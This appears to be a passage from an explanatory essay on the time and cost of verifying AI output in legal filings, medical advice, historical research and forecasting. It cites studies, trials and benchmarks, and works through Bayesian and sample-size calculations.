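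*Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports how long such checks take. Four models took seconds to answer background questions for surveys of medical evidence. People then took between 10 and 60 minutes per survey to assess and fact-check the answers. Three of the models gave no citations even when asked, so they left the checkers no sources to start from.

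Writers can also leave citation checking to their readers, as happened when Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in the New York bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings on 9 April 2026. In a letter to the judge on 18 April, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that the motion contained inaccurate citations and other errors, including AI hallucinations. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who signed the letter, had learned of the errors a week after the filing.

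The firm had policies and training on the use of AI, but its own review missed the errors, which opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner found. Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors* reports that many of the corrections fixed wrong page references or descriptions of rulings, while others removed or replaced authorities that the AI had apparently invented. The motion also misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Because the Code is a real source, finding that error required comparing the quotation with the text.

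Opposing lawyers have a paying client and a reason to look for mistakes. A scientific referee has less reason to, and a patient reading a chatbot's answer has no one to check it for them. Peng and Feng suggest that when checking is laborious, people may even settle for seeing citations and not open them. They have not tested this, but it would explain why a list of unread references can make an answer more convincing.

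In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls the time people spend making AI output trustworthy a "verification tax", to be subtracted from the time saved in producing it. When a lawyer files without checking, the opposing side and the court have to spend that time instead. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January 2026 that errors in AI-assisted briefs waste the time and money of both.

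Some courts now make the writer responsible for checking. UNC Law Library mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Frey cites a federal judge in Texas who requires lawyers to certify that they have checked any AI-drafted language by traditional legal research. Neither requirement covers whether an authority is a fair choice, so the opposing lawyers still have to find the decisions the filer left out.

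## Checking medical claims

Medical advice, like the business advice discussed earlier, can mix claims that are easy to check with claims that are hard to check. Suppose a chatbot with access to a 76-year-old woman's medical record tells her that her heart tracing in March showed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, and that guidelines recommend a blood thinner for someone her age with that condition. It also tells her that her recent tiredness comes from an underactive thyroid gland and that taking the blood thinner will keep her from having a stroke.

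| Claim | Where the evidence is | Rough time | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The March tracing showed atrial fibrillation | Her record | Minutes | Whether the record is right |
| Guidelines recommend a blood thinner | The guideline and the trials behind it | Minutes to hours | Whether she resembles the patients in the trials |
| Her thyroid is making her tired | A blood test | Days | Whether something else is also making her tired |
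| The blood thinner will prevent a stroke | What happens to her | Years | What would have happened without it |

Looking up a guideline works like checking any other citation. The other three kinds of claim need different checks.

### Comparing a summary with the record

Hospitals can use language models to summarise a patient's stay, and a clinician can compare each statement in the summary with the patient's notes. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) recorded how long this takes. They took two summaries for each of 100 patients, one by a doctor and one by a language model, and split them into 13,290 statements. Three clinicians judged each statement against the notes, which took 1,618 hours in total, or about 2.4 minutes per judgment. One AI-written summary was a single paragraph containing 30 statements, and at that pace one clinician would need over an hour to check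 it. A doctor who had treated the patient would probably be quicker.

VeriFact automatically checks statements against a patient's medical record. For each statement, it finds up to 50 relevant facts in the record and uses a language model to judge whether they support it. In one summary, it flagged the claim that a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, since the notes gave a procedure as the reason.

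On AI-written summaries split into sentences, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus up to 92.7% of the time, while individual clinicians matched one another 84.7% of the time. These figures aren't quite comparable, because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes and is easier to match than a single colleague. High agreement is also weak evidence of a low miss rate. The notes supported most of the statements in AI-written summaries, so a program that approved everything would also agree with the clinicians most of the time.

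When at least one of the three clinicians found a statement unsupported, pairs of clinicians agreed only about a third of the time. That is the rate to expect if they split two to one on nearly every such statement, because a split like that leaves only one of the three pairs in agreement.

VeriFact doesn't check whether a summary leaves something out, such as an allergy, and it treats the record as true. Chung and colleagues note that records contain mistaken diagnoses and outdated text that staff have copied forward. A newer model would probably judge the statements better, but errors in the record would still lead to wrong judgments.

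### Ordering a test

Further tests can often confirm or rule out a diagnosis. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a health worker in Nairobi named Njeri, who credits an AI tool with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. Njeri also says she would have missed the defect on any other day. No test can check this second claim, because nobody can repeat the visit without the tool.

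Medical tests also make mistakes, and false alarms make up a larger share of positive results when the disease is rare, just as they do when invented references are rare. A chatbot might send people for a test that misses 10% of cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. If one in 100 of the people tested has the disease, about six out of seven positive results are wrong. Each person with a false positive may then need a scan or a biopsy, which costs far more than the chatbot's suggestion did and can cause harm.

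### Waiting for the outcome

If a woman takes a blood thinner to prevent a stroke and never has one, her doctor still can't tell whether the drug worked. Many people with her condition never have a stroke, and nobody can observe what would have happened to her without the drug.

Some treatments can be checked without a comparison. When a doctor puts a dislocated shoulder back into its socket, the patient can see that the treatment worked. Someone with a stable complaint, such as chronic pain, can alternate between a drug and a dummy pill for a few weeks at a time and compare the results. Neither approach can show that a treatment prevented a death.

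Researchers therefore compare groups of patients. Suppose that following a model's advice lowers the death rate from a serious illness from 10% to 9%. To show this, a trial needs the following number of patients in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) / (0.10 − 0.09)² ≈ 13,500

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% level, which means that if the advice made no difference, the trial would still find a difference by luck one time in twenty. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the supposed effect if it is real. The two products in the second bracket reflect how much the number of deaths in each group varies by luck. With 100 patients in each group, luck would typically shift the difference in death rates by about four percentage points, hiding an effect of one point. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference,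 an effect half as large needs about four times as many patients.

The trial needs about 27,000 patients in all. If following up each one takes half an hour of a nurse's time at $20 an hour, the follow-up alone costs $270,000. A model can produce the advice in seconds, and if that costs ten cents, the follow-up costs 2.7 million times as much.

That comparison is somewhat unfair, because one trial serves everyone who later gets the same treatment. A drug company can spread the cost over millions of identical pills, but a model's advice differs from patient to patient, and its developer may replace the model before the trial ends.

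Even a successful trial doesn't show which patients benefited. Suppose 91 of every 100 patients survive with the advice and 90 survive without it. If the advice harms nobody, it saves one patient in 100, but nobody can identify which one. Advice that saves three patients in 100 and kills two would produce the same survival rate.

### Expert ratings

Large trials are rare, so people often judge medical AI by whether experts approve of the results. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, has tested a tool called AI Consult using both expert ratings and patient outcomes. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, type their notes into a computer, and AI Consult responds with advice and a green, yellow or red signal.

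In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), independent physicians rated care from a set of 39,849 visits. Clinicians who had the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They gave 52 of 103 clinical officers access to the decision support tool and followed nearly 10,000 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool decided whether each treatment had failed, for example because the symptoms persisted or the officer had missed a diagnosis.

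Experts also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

The tool's effect on patients' outcomes was much less clear. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The tool may have had a modest benefit, but the trial didn't establish one.

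The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients in each group, or about 16,200 with the trial's allowance for patients who share a clinician. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

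Ratings may have improved without clearly better outcomes for several reasons. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and considered about 92% safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5%. Many patients may have had infections that would have cleared up with either group's treatment. Officers could also copy the tool's suggestions into the notes that experts later rated, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

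The trial also took long enough for the technology to advance. It tested GPT-4o as it stood in May 2025, and the results came out in the summer of 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe the results as a benchmark for their time and expect newer models to do better.

Experts can also agree on a treatment that harms patients. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats seemed to lead to sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in 1989 researchers stopped part of a large trial early because patients taking either of two such drugs had died more than twice as often as those taking a placebo.

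### Benchmark scores

Developers and researchers often test medical AI on written cases with known answers, but a model's score on such a test can be a poor guide to how well people do when they use it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some physicians access to a language model while they worked through such cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had an hour for up to six cases. Physicians with the model scored a median of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

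In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the people who didn't use them. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for the people using them.

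When talking to the models, some participants left out symptoms in the written description, and some didn't use a correct suggestion when they got one. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a user who can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one would still have trouble choosing between them.

Even the answer format can change a model's score. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six models on judging how urgently patients needed care in 60 written cases. On the same plain-language questions, the models were right 84.4% of the time when they had to answer with a single letter and 78.7% when they answered freely. Patients at home usually get a free-text answer, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for them.

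### Second readers

Hospitals can ask a doctor to check an AI system's advice before anyone acts on it, but this works only if the doctor notices when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included training in critically evaluating AI output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

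Physicians who received the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice.

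*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment with a more extreme result. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists had reason to trust the rest. A system used in a hospital might well make fewer mistakes, but that could make doctors less watchful.

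Showing doctors the sources behind an AI answer seems to help, but it doesn't prevent every error. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an AI answer with citations, rated whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

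In 48 cases a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the AI's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation supported it. These numbers are small, and physicians already inclined to accept the AI's answer may have read the citations more generously. Still, a citation that appears to support a wrong answer may be worse than no citation, because it gives the physician a reason to stop checking.

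*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to corroborate. If so, second readers are least reliable on the claims where they are most needed. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a review of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, in which people with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies. On average, though, people with AI did slightly worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. To beat both, the person has to know when to overrule the AI, which requires being able to check its advice.

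### Advice that patients have never been able to check

Patients have always acted on medical advice they couldn't check. Someone with appendicitis can't judge the diagnosis or the surgeon's technique, but would be foolish to refuse the operation for that reason. It may therefore seem unfair to insist that patients be able to check a chatbot's advice.

Patients who trust a doctor rely on checks that other people have made. Before a doctor can practise alone, a licensing body requires exams and supervised training, and it can later take the licence away. Patients can sue a careless doctor, which gives doctors a reason to be careful. In many countries, companies must also run trials before selling a new drug, so patients don't each have to find out whether it works.

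Neither a negligence ruling nor patients' trust shows that a particular piece of medical advice is correct. Courts in these cases usually ask whether the doctor acted as a competent colleague would have, and a competent doctor can be wrong. Patients paid doctors for bloodletting for centuries, although it rarely helped them.

Licensing also fits doctors better than it fits AI models, because a doctor usually changes little in the year after passing an exam, while a company can replace a model overnight. For now, clinics that use AI mostly rely on the licence of the person using it. In the Kenyan trial, the clinical officers kept full responsibility for their patients, and the country's medical device regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small British pilot study, concludes that AI should only support decisions,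 because responsibility for them currently rests with human practitioners.

This arrangement makes someone responsible for mistakes, but that person may not have time to catch them. The typical visit in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes, while a clinician working at the pace Chung and colleagues measured would need an hour or more to check one AI-written summary.

Someone who asks a chatbot at home has no practitioner in between, but can still avoid the most expensive check, a new trial, when the chatbot recommends a treatment that researchers have already tested. The woman with atrial fibrillation can look up most of the outcome claim, because large trials have already shown that blood thinners prevent strokes in people with her condition. The trials didn't test whether the chatbot was right to recommend the drug to her, and it may not know, for instance, that she once had a bleeding ulcer,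 but her doctor can check whether the drug suits her.

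## Checking historical claims

Checking a claim about the past depends on surviving evidence, because no future event will settle it. Sometimes the evidence is ample, and a checker can confirm in seconds from any encyclopedia that, for example, the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years War, dates from 24 October 1648. ACOUP's *Collections* (2025), a historian's essay on how historical research works, observes that many people imagine all of history as a fixed set of known data like this.

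Checking a claim about an unpublished letter takes far more work than generating the claim. A chatbot might claim that a merchant in Bremen wrote to his brother on 3 May 1847 that rioters had burned a grain store. The checker has to find the archive that holds the letter, travel there or order a scan, and read German in Kurrent, an old handwriting that few Germans can read today. That could mean weeks of waiting and a day of work. Claims about causes can be even harder to check. A checker could read every surviving letter from 1618 and still not find one that settles why the Thirty Years' War began.

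### From the web page back to the witness

Historians call their methods for judging evidence source criticism. The first step is to find the earliest source for a statement. Three websites might mention the Bremen fire, two without a source and one citing a local history from the 1920s, which cites the merchant's letter in a footnote. A reader can follow most of these citations online in an hour or so, but checking the letter itself takes weeks. A chatbot's sentence may come with no source at all, so the reader has no citation to start from.

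The checker also has to check whether the sources are independent or copy one another. For example, Sarah Falls, head of researcher engagement at the Library of Virginia, estimated that chatbots generate 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* published the estimate, beSpacific's *Librarians Aren’t Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About* reposted it, and Gizmodo summarised it under the same headline. All three pages rely on one librarian's estimate, which takes a minute to spot because Gizmodo names its source.

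Generated text makes copying much harder to spot. LLMpedia's *Source criticism*, an encyclopedia entry written by GPT-5-mini, carries a notice that it may contain hallucinations. Anyone can paste a sentence from such a page into a blog without the notice, and ten blogs that do so look like ten independent sources. Human copyists often repeat a mistake, such as a misspelt name, which reveals the copying, but language models can reword a sentence every time, which removes that clue.

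Agreement between sources is much stronger evidence when the sources are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any sources are checked, that the grain store burned, and a source of this kind is ten times as likely to report a fire if there was one as if there wasn't. One report raises the chance to about 53%, two independent reports to 92%, and three to 99%. If the second and third writers copied the first, the chance stays at 53%.

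An original source can still be wrong, so the checker considers what its writer could have known and whether he had a reason to distort it. A merchant who described a fire in the 1840s may have watched it from his window or heard about it at the exchange, and he may have had grain in the store and an insurance claim to support. Judging this takes knowledge of the period. A specialist might need an hour, while a newcomer might need weeks of reading. Tucker, in *Miracles, historical testimonies, and probabilities*, credits German biblical critics of the late eighteenth century with first developing this critical approach to testimony. The approach requires a particular witness to examine, but a chatbot's summary may blend the merchant's words with those of later writers, so the reader can't tell who saw what.

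### What silence means

If the city's fire register has no entry for the grain store, how much that counts against the claim that it burned depends on how likely the register is to show such a fire. If the claim had a 50% chance of being true and the register would list nine in ten such fires, the missing entry lowers that chance to 9%. If most of the register has been lost and only one such fire in twenty would still appear, the chance falls only to 49%. To find out which case applies, a checker has to learn how clerks kept the register and how much of it survives, which can take longer than reading it.

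Librarians reason the same way about references that chatbots have made up. Emilia Marcyk of Michigan State University told WCMU (2026), a public radio station, that she can't definitively prove an article doesn't exist, but she can say where she would expect to find it and that it isn't there. This works well for published articles, which are recorded in many catalogues, but less well for a letter, which exists in one copy, possibly in an uncatalogued box. Falls says it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist."

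Popular Science's *Librarians can't keep up with bad AI* quotes a notice from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs a large archive, warning that generative AI tools always produce an answer, even when the historical sources don't contain one. This is overstated, since chatbots do sometimes say that they don't know. But an invented document hides a gap in the sources that a historian would want to know about, and archive staff have to spend time searching for the document. According to heise online's *AI*, the Red Cross also had to assure people that a missing document doesn't mean it is withholding information.

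### Can anyone test a claim about the past?

The philosopher Carol Cleland disagrees with people who judge the study of the past inferior to experimental science because past events can't be rerun. Her argument rests on what the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination, meaning that an event usually leaves many more traces than are needed to infer that it happened. A smashed window leaves hundreds of fragments, and a handful is enough to show that it broke. To hide the breakage, someone would have to remove nearly all the fragments.

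Researchers can test rival explanations of a past event by looking for a trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others. Cleland (2013) calls this a smoking gun in *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun*. One of her cases is the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Geologists found a thin layer of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids, in rocks from the time of the extinction around the world. An asteroid impact explained the layer better than gradual climate change did.

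The philosopher Derek Turner objected in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that Cleland's conclusion doesn't follow. An event can leave more than enough traces to establish what happened, while the traces people can find still fit several explanations. If the merchant burned his letters, the smoke and ash were traces too, but no historian can recover the letters' contents from them. Turner (2013) also thinks that Cleland underrates prediction because she defines it too narrowly. For example, a historian can predict from the Bremen claim that an insurer's ledger, if one survives, will show a payment for the grain store. Looking for the ledger tests the claim, though only on evidence that happens to exist.

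Aviezer Tucker, a philosopher at the University of Ostrava, has an account of human history similar to Cleland's account of extinctions and rocks. In Tucker's *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004), historians infer a common cause from evidence that preserves information about it. If the merchant, a reporter and the insurer all name the same owner without having been in contact, a real fire explains their agreement much better than coincidence does. A rumour that reached all three would explain it equally well, so it is important to check that the sources are independent. Tucker's *Historiographic Reasoning* (2025) uses Bayesian probability, as in the fire calculation above, and treats the resulting knowledge as probable, not certain.

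These arguments are much better at establishing whether something happened than why. Historians agree that Protestant nobles threw two of the king's governors out of a window in Prague in May 1618. They disagree over how much of the war that followed was due to religion, to the struggle between the emperor and the German princes, or to foreign rulers who saw an opportunity. Historians with the same documents can still weigh these causes differently, because ranking them means judging what would have happened if one had been absent. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence doesn't settle which interpretation is right. Claims about business plans raise the same difficulty, as the next section explains.

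The evidence still rules out many explanations. For example, Sweden's invasion of Germany in 1630 can't have started the Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618. *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism* notes that historians revise their beliefs all the time, and distinguishes them from Holocaust deniers by how they treat evidence. So a reader can check the facts that an explanation of the war relies on, and whether specialists take it seriously, but neither check shows that it is the best explanation.

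### How well models know history

In *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (August 2024), Hauser, Kondor and colleagues tested seven models on a databank covering more than 600 past societies. The models typically had to say whether a society had a feature, such as writing, and whether the evidence was direct or only inferred. They scored between 33.6% and 46%, against 25% for guessing among the four possible answers. On presence or absence alone, they scored between 57.6% and 63.2%, against 50% for guessing, so they were also weak on plain facts.

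Those models are now old, and some of the answers were less certain than others. Experts had reviewed 14,000 of the 36,000 entries, although the researchers expected further review to change fewer than 5%. Some historical numbers have no agreed value to check against, such as the Roman Empire's peak population, which estimates put anywhere from 50 million to over 150 million.

Newer models do extremely well on school exams. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Polish school-leaving history exams from 2023 to 2025. The two best models averaged over 96%, compared with 44.1% for pupils. The exams and official answers are online, so they may have been in the models' training data.

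Many of the questions that models failed required source criticism. In one, models had to identify the earliest of three documents from extracts. Most recognised the documents but couldn't put them in order. On a question about two passages from a chronicle, six of the eight models compared the events described and ignored the chronicler's situation.

The official marking scheme, applied with the help of a trained examiner, almost never penalised a wrong conclusion in a well-written essay. On some topics the expected answer was to reject the proposed thesis, at least in part, but GPT-5.4 argued for it in two-thirds of its essays on those topics. Essays that argued the wrong side averaged 14.68 marks out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that argued the right side.

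Research-level questions are much harder for models. In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 400 questions written by historians about the examinations that selected China's imperial officials for 1,300 years. The best model scored 28 out of 100 on the three main types of question, and a different prompt raised the highest score to 36. The models were weakest at reconciling conflicting records, where most met between 2% and 12% of the marking criteria. Historians who could consult books did far better than the models at explaining terms and establishing facts, though the models were competitive on reasoning questions. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models tested, marked the answers, and its scores correlated with historians' at 0.77.

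Making these questions checkable took a lot of expert work. The historians drew on 125 references and wrote 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 per question, and a second historian reviewed each question. They tried using language models to help write the reference answers but gave up because of the errors. They also discarded questions that were too contested for stable criteria, so the benchmark can't measure how well a model judges a dispute like the one over the Thirty Years War.

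### Machines that read old documents

Of all archival tasks, AI has the best record in transcription, since anyone who can read the page can check the transcript against it. Difficulty varies with the material. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026), scanning software followed by correction with a language model got as few as 4.93% of the words wrong in old newspapers. In *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026), a purpose-built program misread 21% of the words in handwritten court rolls, and correction by Gemini 3 Pro reduced that to 12%. On a 300-word page, error rates of 4.93% and 12% mean about 15 and 36 wrong words.

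The newest models are still worse at reading medieval handwriting than print. RISE, a research support group at the University of Basel, runs a continuing benchmark. In autumn 2026, the best score on fifteenth-century German manuscripts was 88.4 out of 100, compared with 99.1 on printed adverts in Gothic type. Scores can also vary widely between runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 92 on a set of company minutes in one run and 25 in another the same week, though the settings may have differed.

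An average error rate is a poor guide to whether a particular transcription is safe to use. If the machine's only error in a 1,500-character letter is reading 1847 as 1841, the character error rate is under 0.07%, but the date of the fire is wrong by six years. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of Uruguayan documents that include records of human rights investigations, criticises the standard measures for treating all errors alike. Older scanning software tended to leave garbled words that a reader could spot, but a language model can replace an illegible word with a plausible one, and the mistake is then visible only by comparison with the original image. Smaller models sometimes add text, and in the newspaper study one of them raised the character error rate of a scanning program's output from 3.66% to 4.80%.

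RISE (2026) spent about $453 on 60,896 model requests up to March, or about three-quarters of a cent each. Scoring the answers also cost little, because people had already prepared correct answers for the 597 test files. A newly found letter has no prepared answer, so someone has to compare the transcription with the scan. If a reader of Kurrent, an old German script, charges $60 an hour and takes twenty minutes, the check costs $20, more than 2,500 times as much as the transcription. That may still be less than the cost of transcribing the letter from scratch, and the court-roll researchers report that their programs save specialists in old handwriting a significant amount of time.

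Transcription errors also weaken any conclusion drawn from finding nothing in the records. Some institutions, including the European Parliament's archives and Luxembourg's national library, now let the public question an AI assistant, as *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history* describes. Such a tool can find only text that has been scanned and transcribed correctly. If a man's name appears once in the court rolls, and 12% of the words in the transcription are wrong, a search for the exact name has roughly a one in eight chance of missing him. The true chance is probably higher, because a language model has less to go on when transcribing a rare surname than an ordinary word.

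## Checking forecasts and strategic advice

If a chatbot predicts that India's central bank will cut interest rates by the end of March, nobody can check the prediction today, but anyone can check it in April by reading the news. Strategic advice is harder to check because it is a claim about what difference a choice will make. An adviser who recommends entering the Indian market is claiming that the company will do better if it enters than if it stays out. The company can do only one of the two, so nobody ever sees how the other would have turned out.

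### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose the company enters India and its profits double within five years. The adviser will probably take the credit, even though a boom at home might have doubled profits anyway, and the same money spent on a new factory might have tripled them.

The outcome of a decision is weak evidence about the quality of the advice behind it. Suppose that good advice raises a company's chance of doubling its profits from 30% to 40%, that worthless advice leaves it at 30%, and that the directors start out thinking the two equally likely. If profits double, the chance that the advice was good rises from 50% to 57%, which is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30). If they don't, it falls to 46%. Medical researchers address this problem by comparing large groups of patients, but a company has few others to compare itself with, because few face the same choice in the same year.

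A conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if something else does, is easy to mistake for advice. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, gives the example of an election. A bad economy can turn voters against the government and last into the following year, so a forecaster may be right that the economy will be worse if the opposition wins, even if the opposition does nothing to harm it. Similarly, firms that enter India may mostly be firms that were already growing fast, so a forecast that a firm will grow faster if it enters India may not mean that entering would cause the growth.

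About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company now tries to isolate causes by having an AI make many conditional forecasts that differ in one respect. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for an AI. No study has measured how well this works, and the method can only cover circumstances that somebody thought to include.

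The institute is testing causal forecasts on Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, then compare the results of both choices. They can't do this with a company, but they may learn from the game how much accuracy AI systems lose when they move from predicting events to predicting the effects of choices.

### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores are averaged over many forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

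Here are two chatbots' forecasts for three events.

| Event | Happened? | Chatbot A | A's score | Chatbot B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The central bank cuts rates by March | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| The government raises import duties by June | No | 30% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.16 |
| A rival opens a factory by December | No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.31 | | 0.23 |

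Both chatbots gave the actual outcome more than a 50% chance on the same two events. Chatbot A was so confident in its wrong forecast about the factory that it did worse overall than someone who said 50% every time.

Popular accounts sometimes leave out the squaring, without which forecasters can improve their expected scores by exaggerating. In Globes' *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות* (2026), the psychologist Michael Gilad, who has studied about a million contracts from prediction markets (where people bet on events), explains the score as the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Under that rule, someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an average distance of 0.42 by saying so, but only 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen. With squared distances, the honest forecast has the better expected score, 0.21 against 0.30.

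A single outcome can't prove a forecast wrong unless the forecaster claimed certainty. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. In November Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, passed Lean's checks. Events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, so it is stronger evidence against these forecasters that they have underestimated AI progress every year.

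### How long a track record takes

Suppose an adviser claims to be right 70% of the time, and the directors want to rule out a true figure of 60%. With the same 5% level and 80% power as the medical trial in the section on medicine, the number of settled predictions they need is:

n = (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3))² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 180

Telling an adviser that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time takes about 180 decisions, or 90 years at two large decisions a year. In ten years there would be 20 decisions, of which the 70% adviser gets 14 right on average and the 60% adviser gets 12. But the 60% adviser has a one in four chance of getting 14 or more right, and the 70% adviser has almost the same chance of getting 12 or fewer. If neither adviser's true rate is known, comparing them takes about 350 predictions from each.

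Even 90 years is optimistic, because it assumes that the directors can tell whether each decision was right and that the adviser stays the same. An AI company may replace its model several times a year. The questions also have to be comparable, since anyone can be right 95% of the time by predicting only outcomes that are almost certain.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

Short-term forecasts avoid most of these problems, because hundreds of them can be checked within months. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI systems on events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. In *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, expert forecasters beat the best language model.

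The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolating from them, which the institute admits becomes less reliable over time.

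Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has an interest in disputing this result, but its objections are reasonable. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had seen. A system can score well by repeating market prices without adding any information.

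On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

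Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the Cup, also holds a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, with each group pooling its predictions. In spring 2026 the bots trailed by 1.25 points per question, but Metaculus calculated from the 99 shared questions that the true gap could be anything from 4.87 points in the professionals' favour to 2.37 in the bots'. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won the summer round by 0.26 points, a gap that chance could easily produce. They had won by 20 points a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer round.

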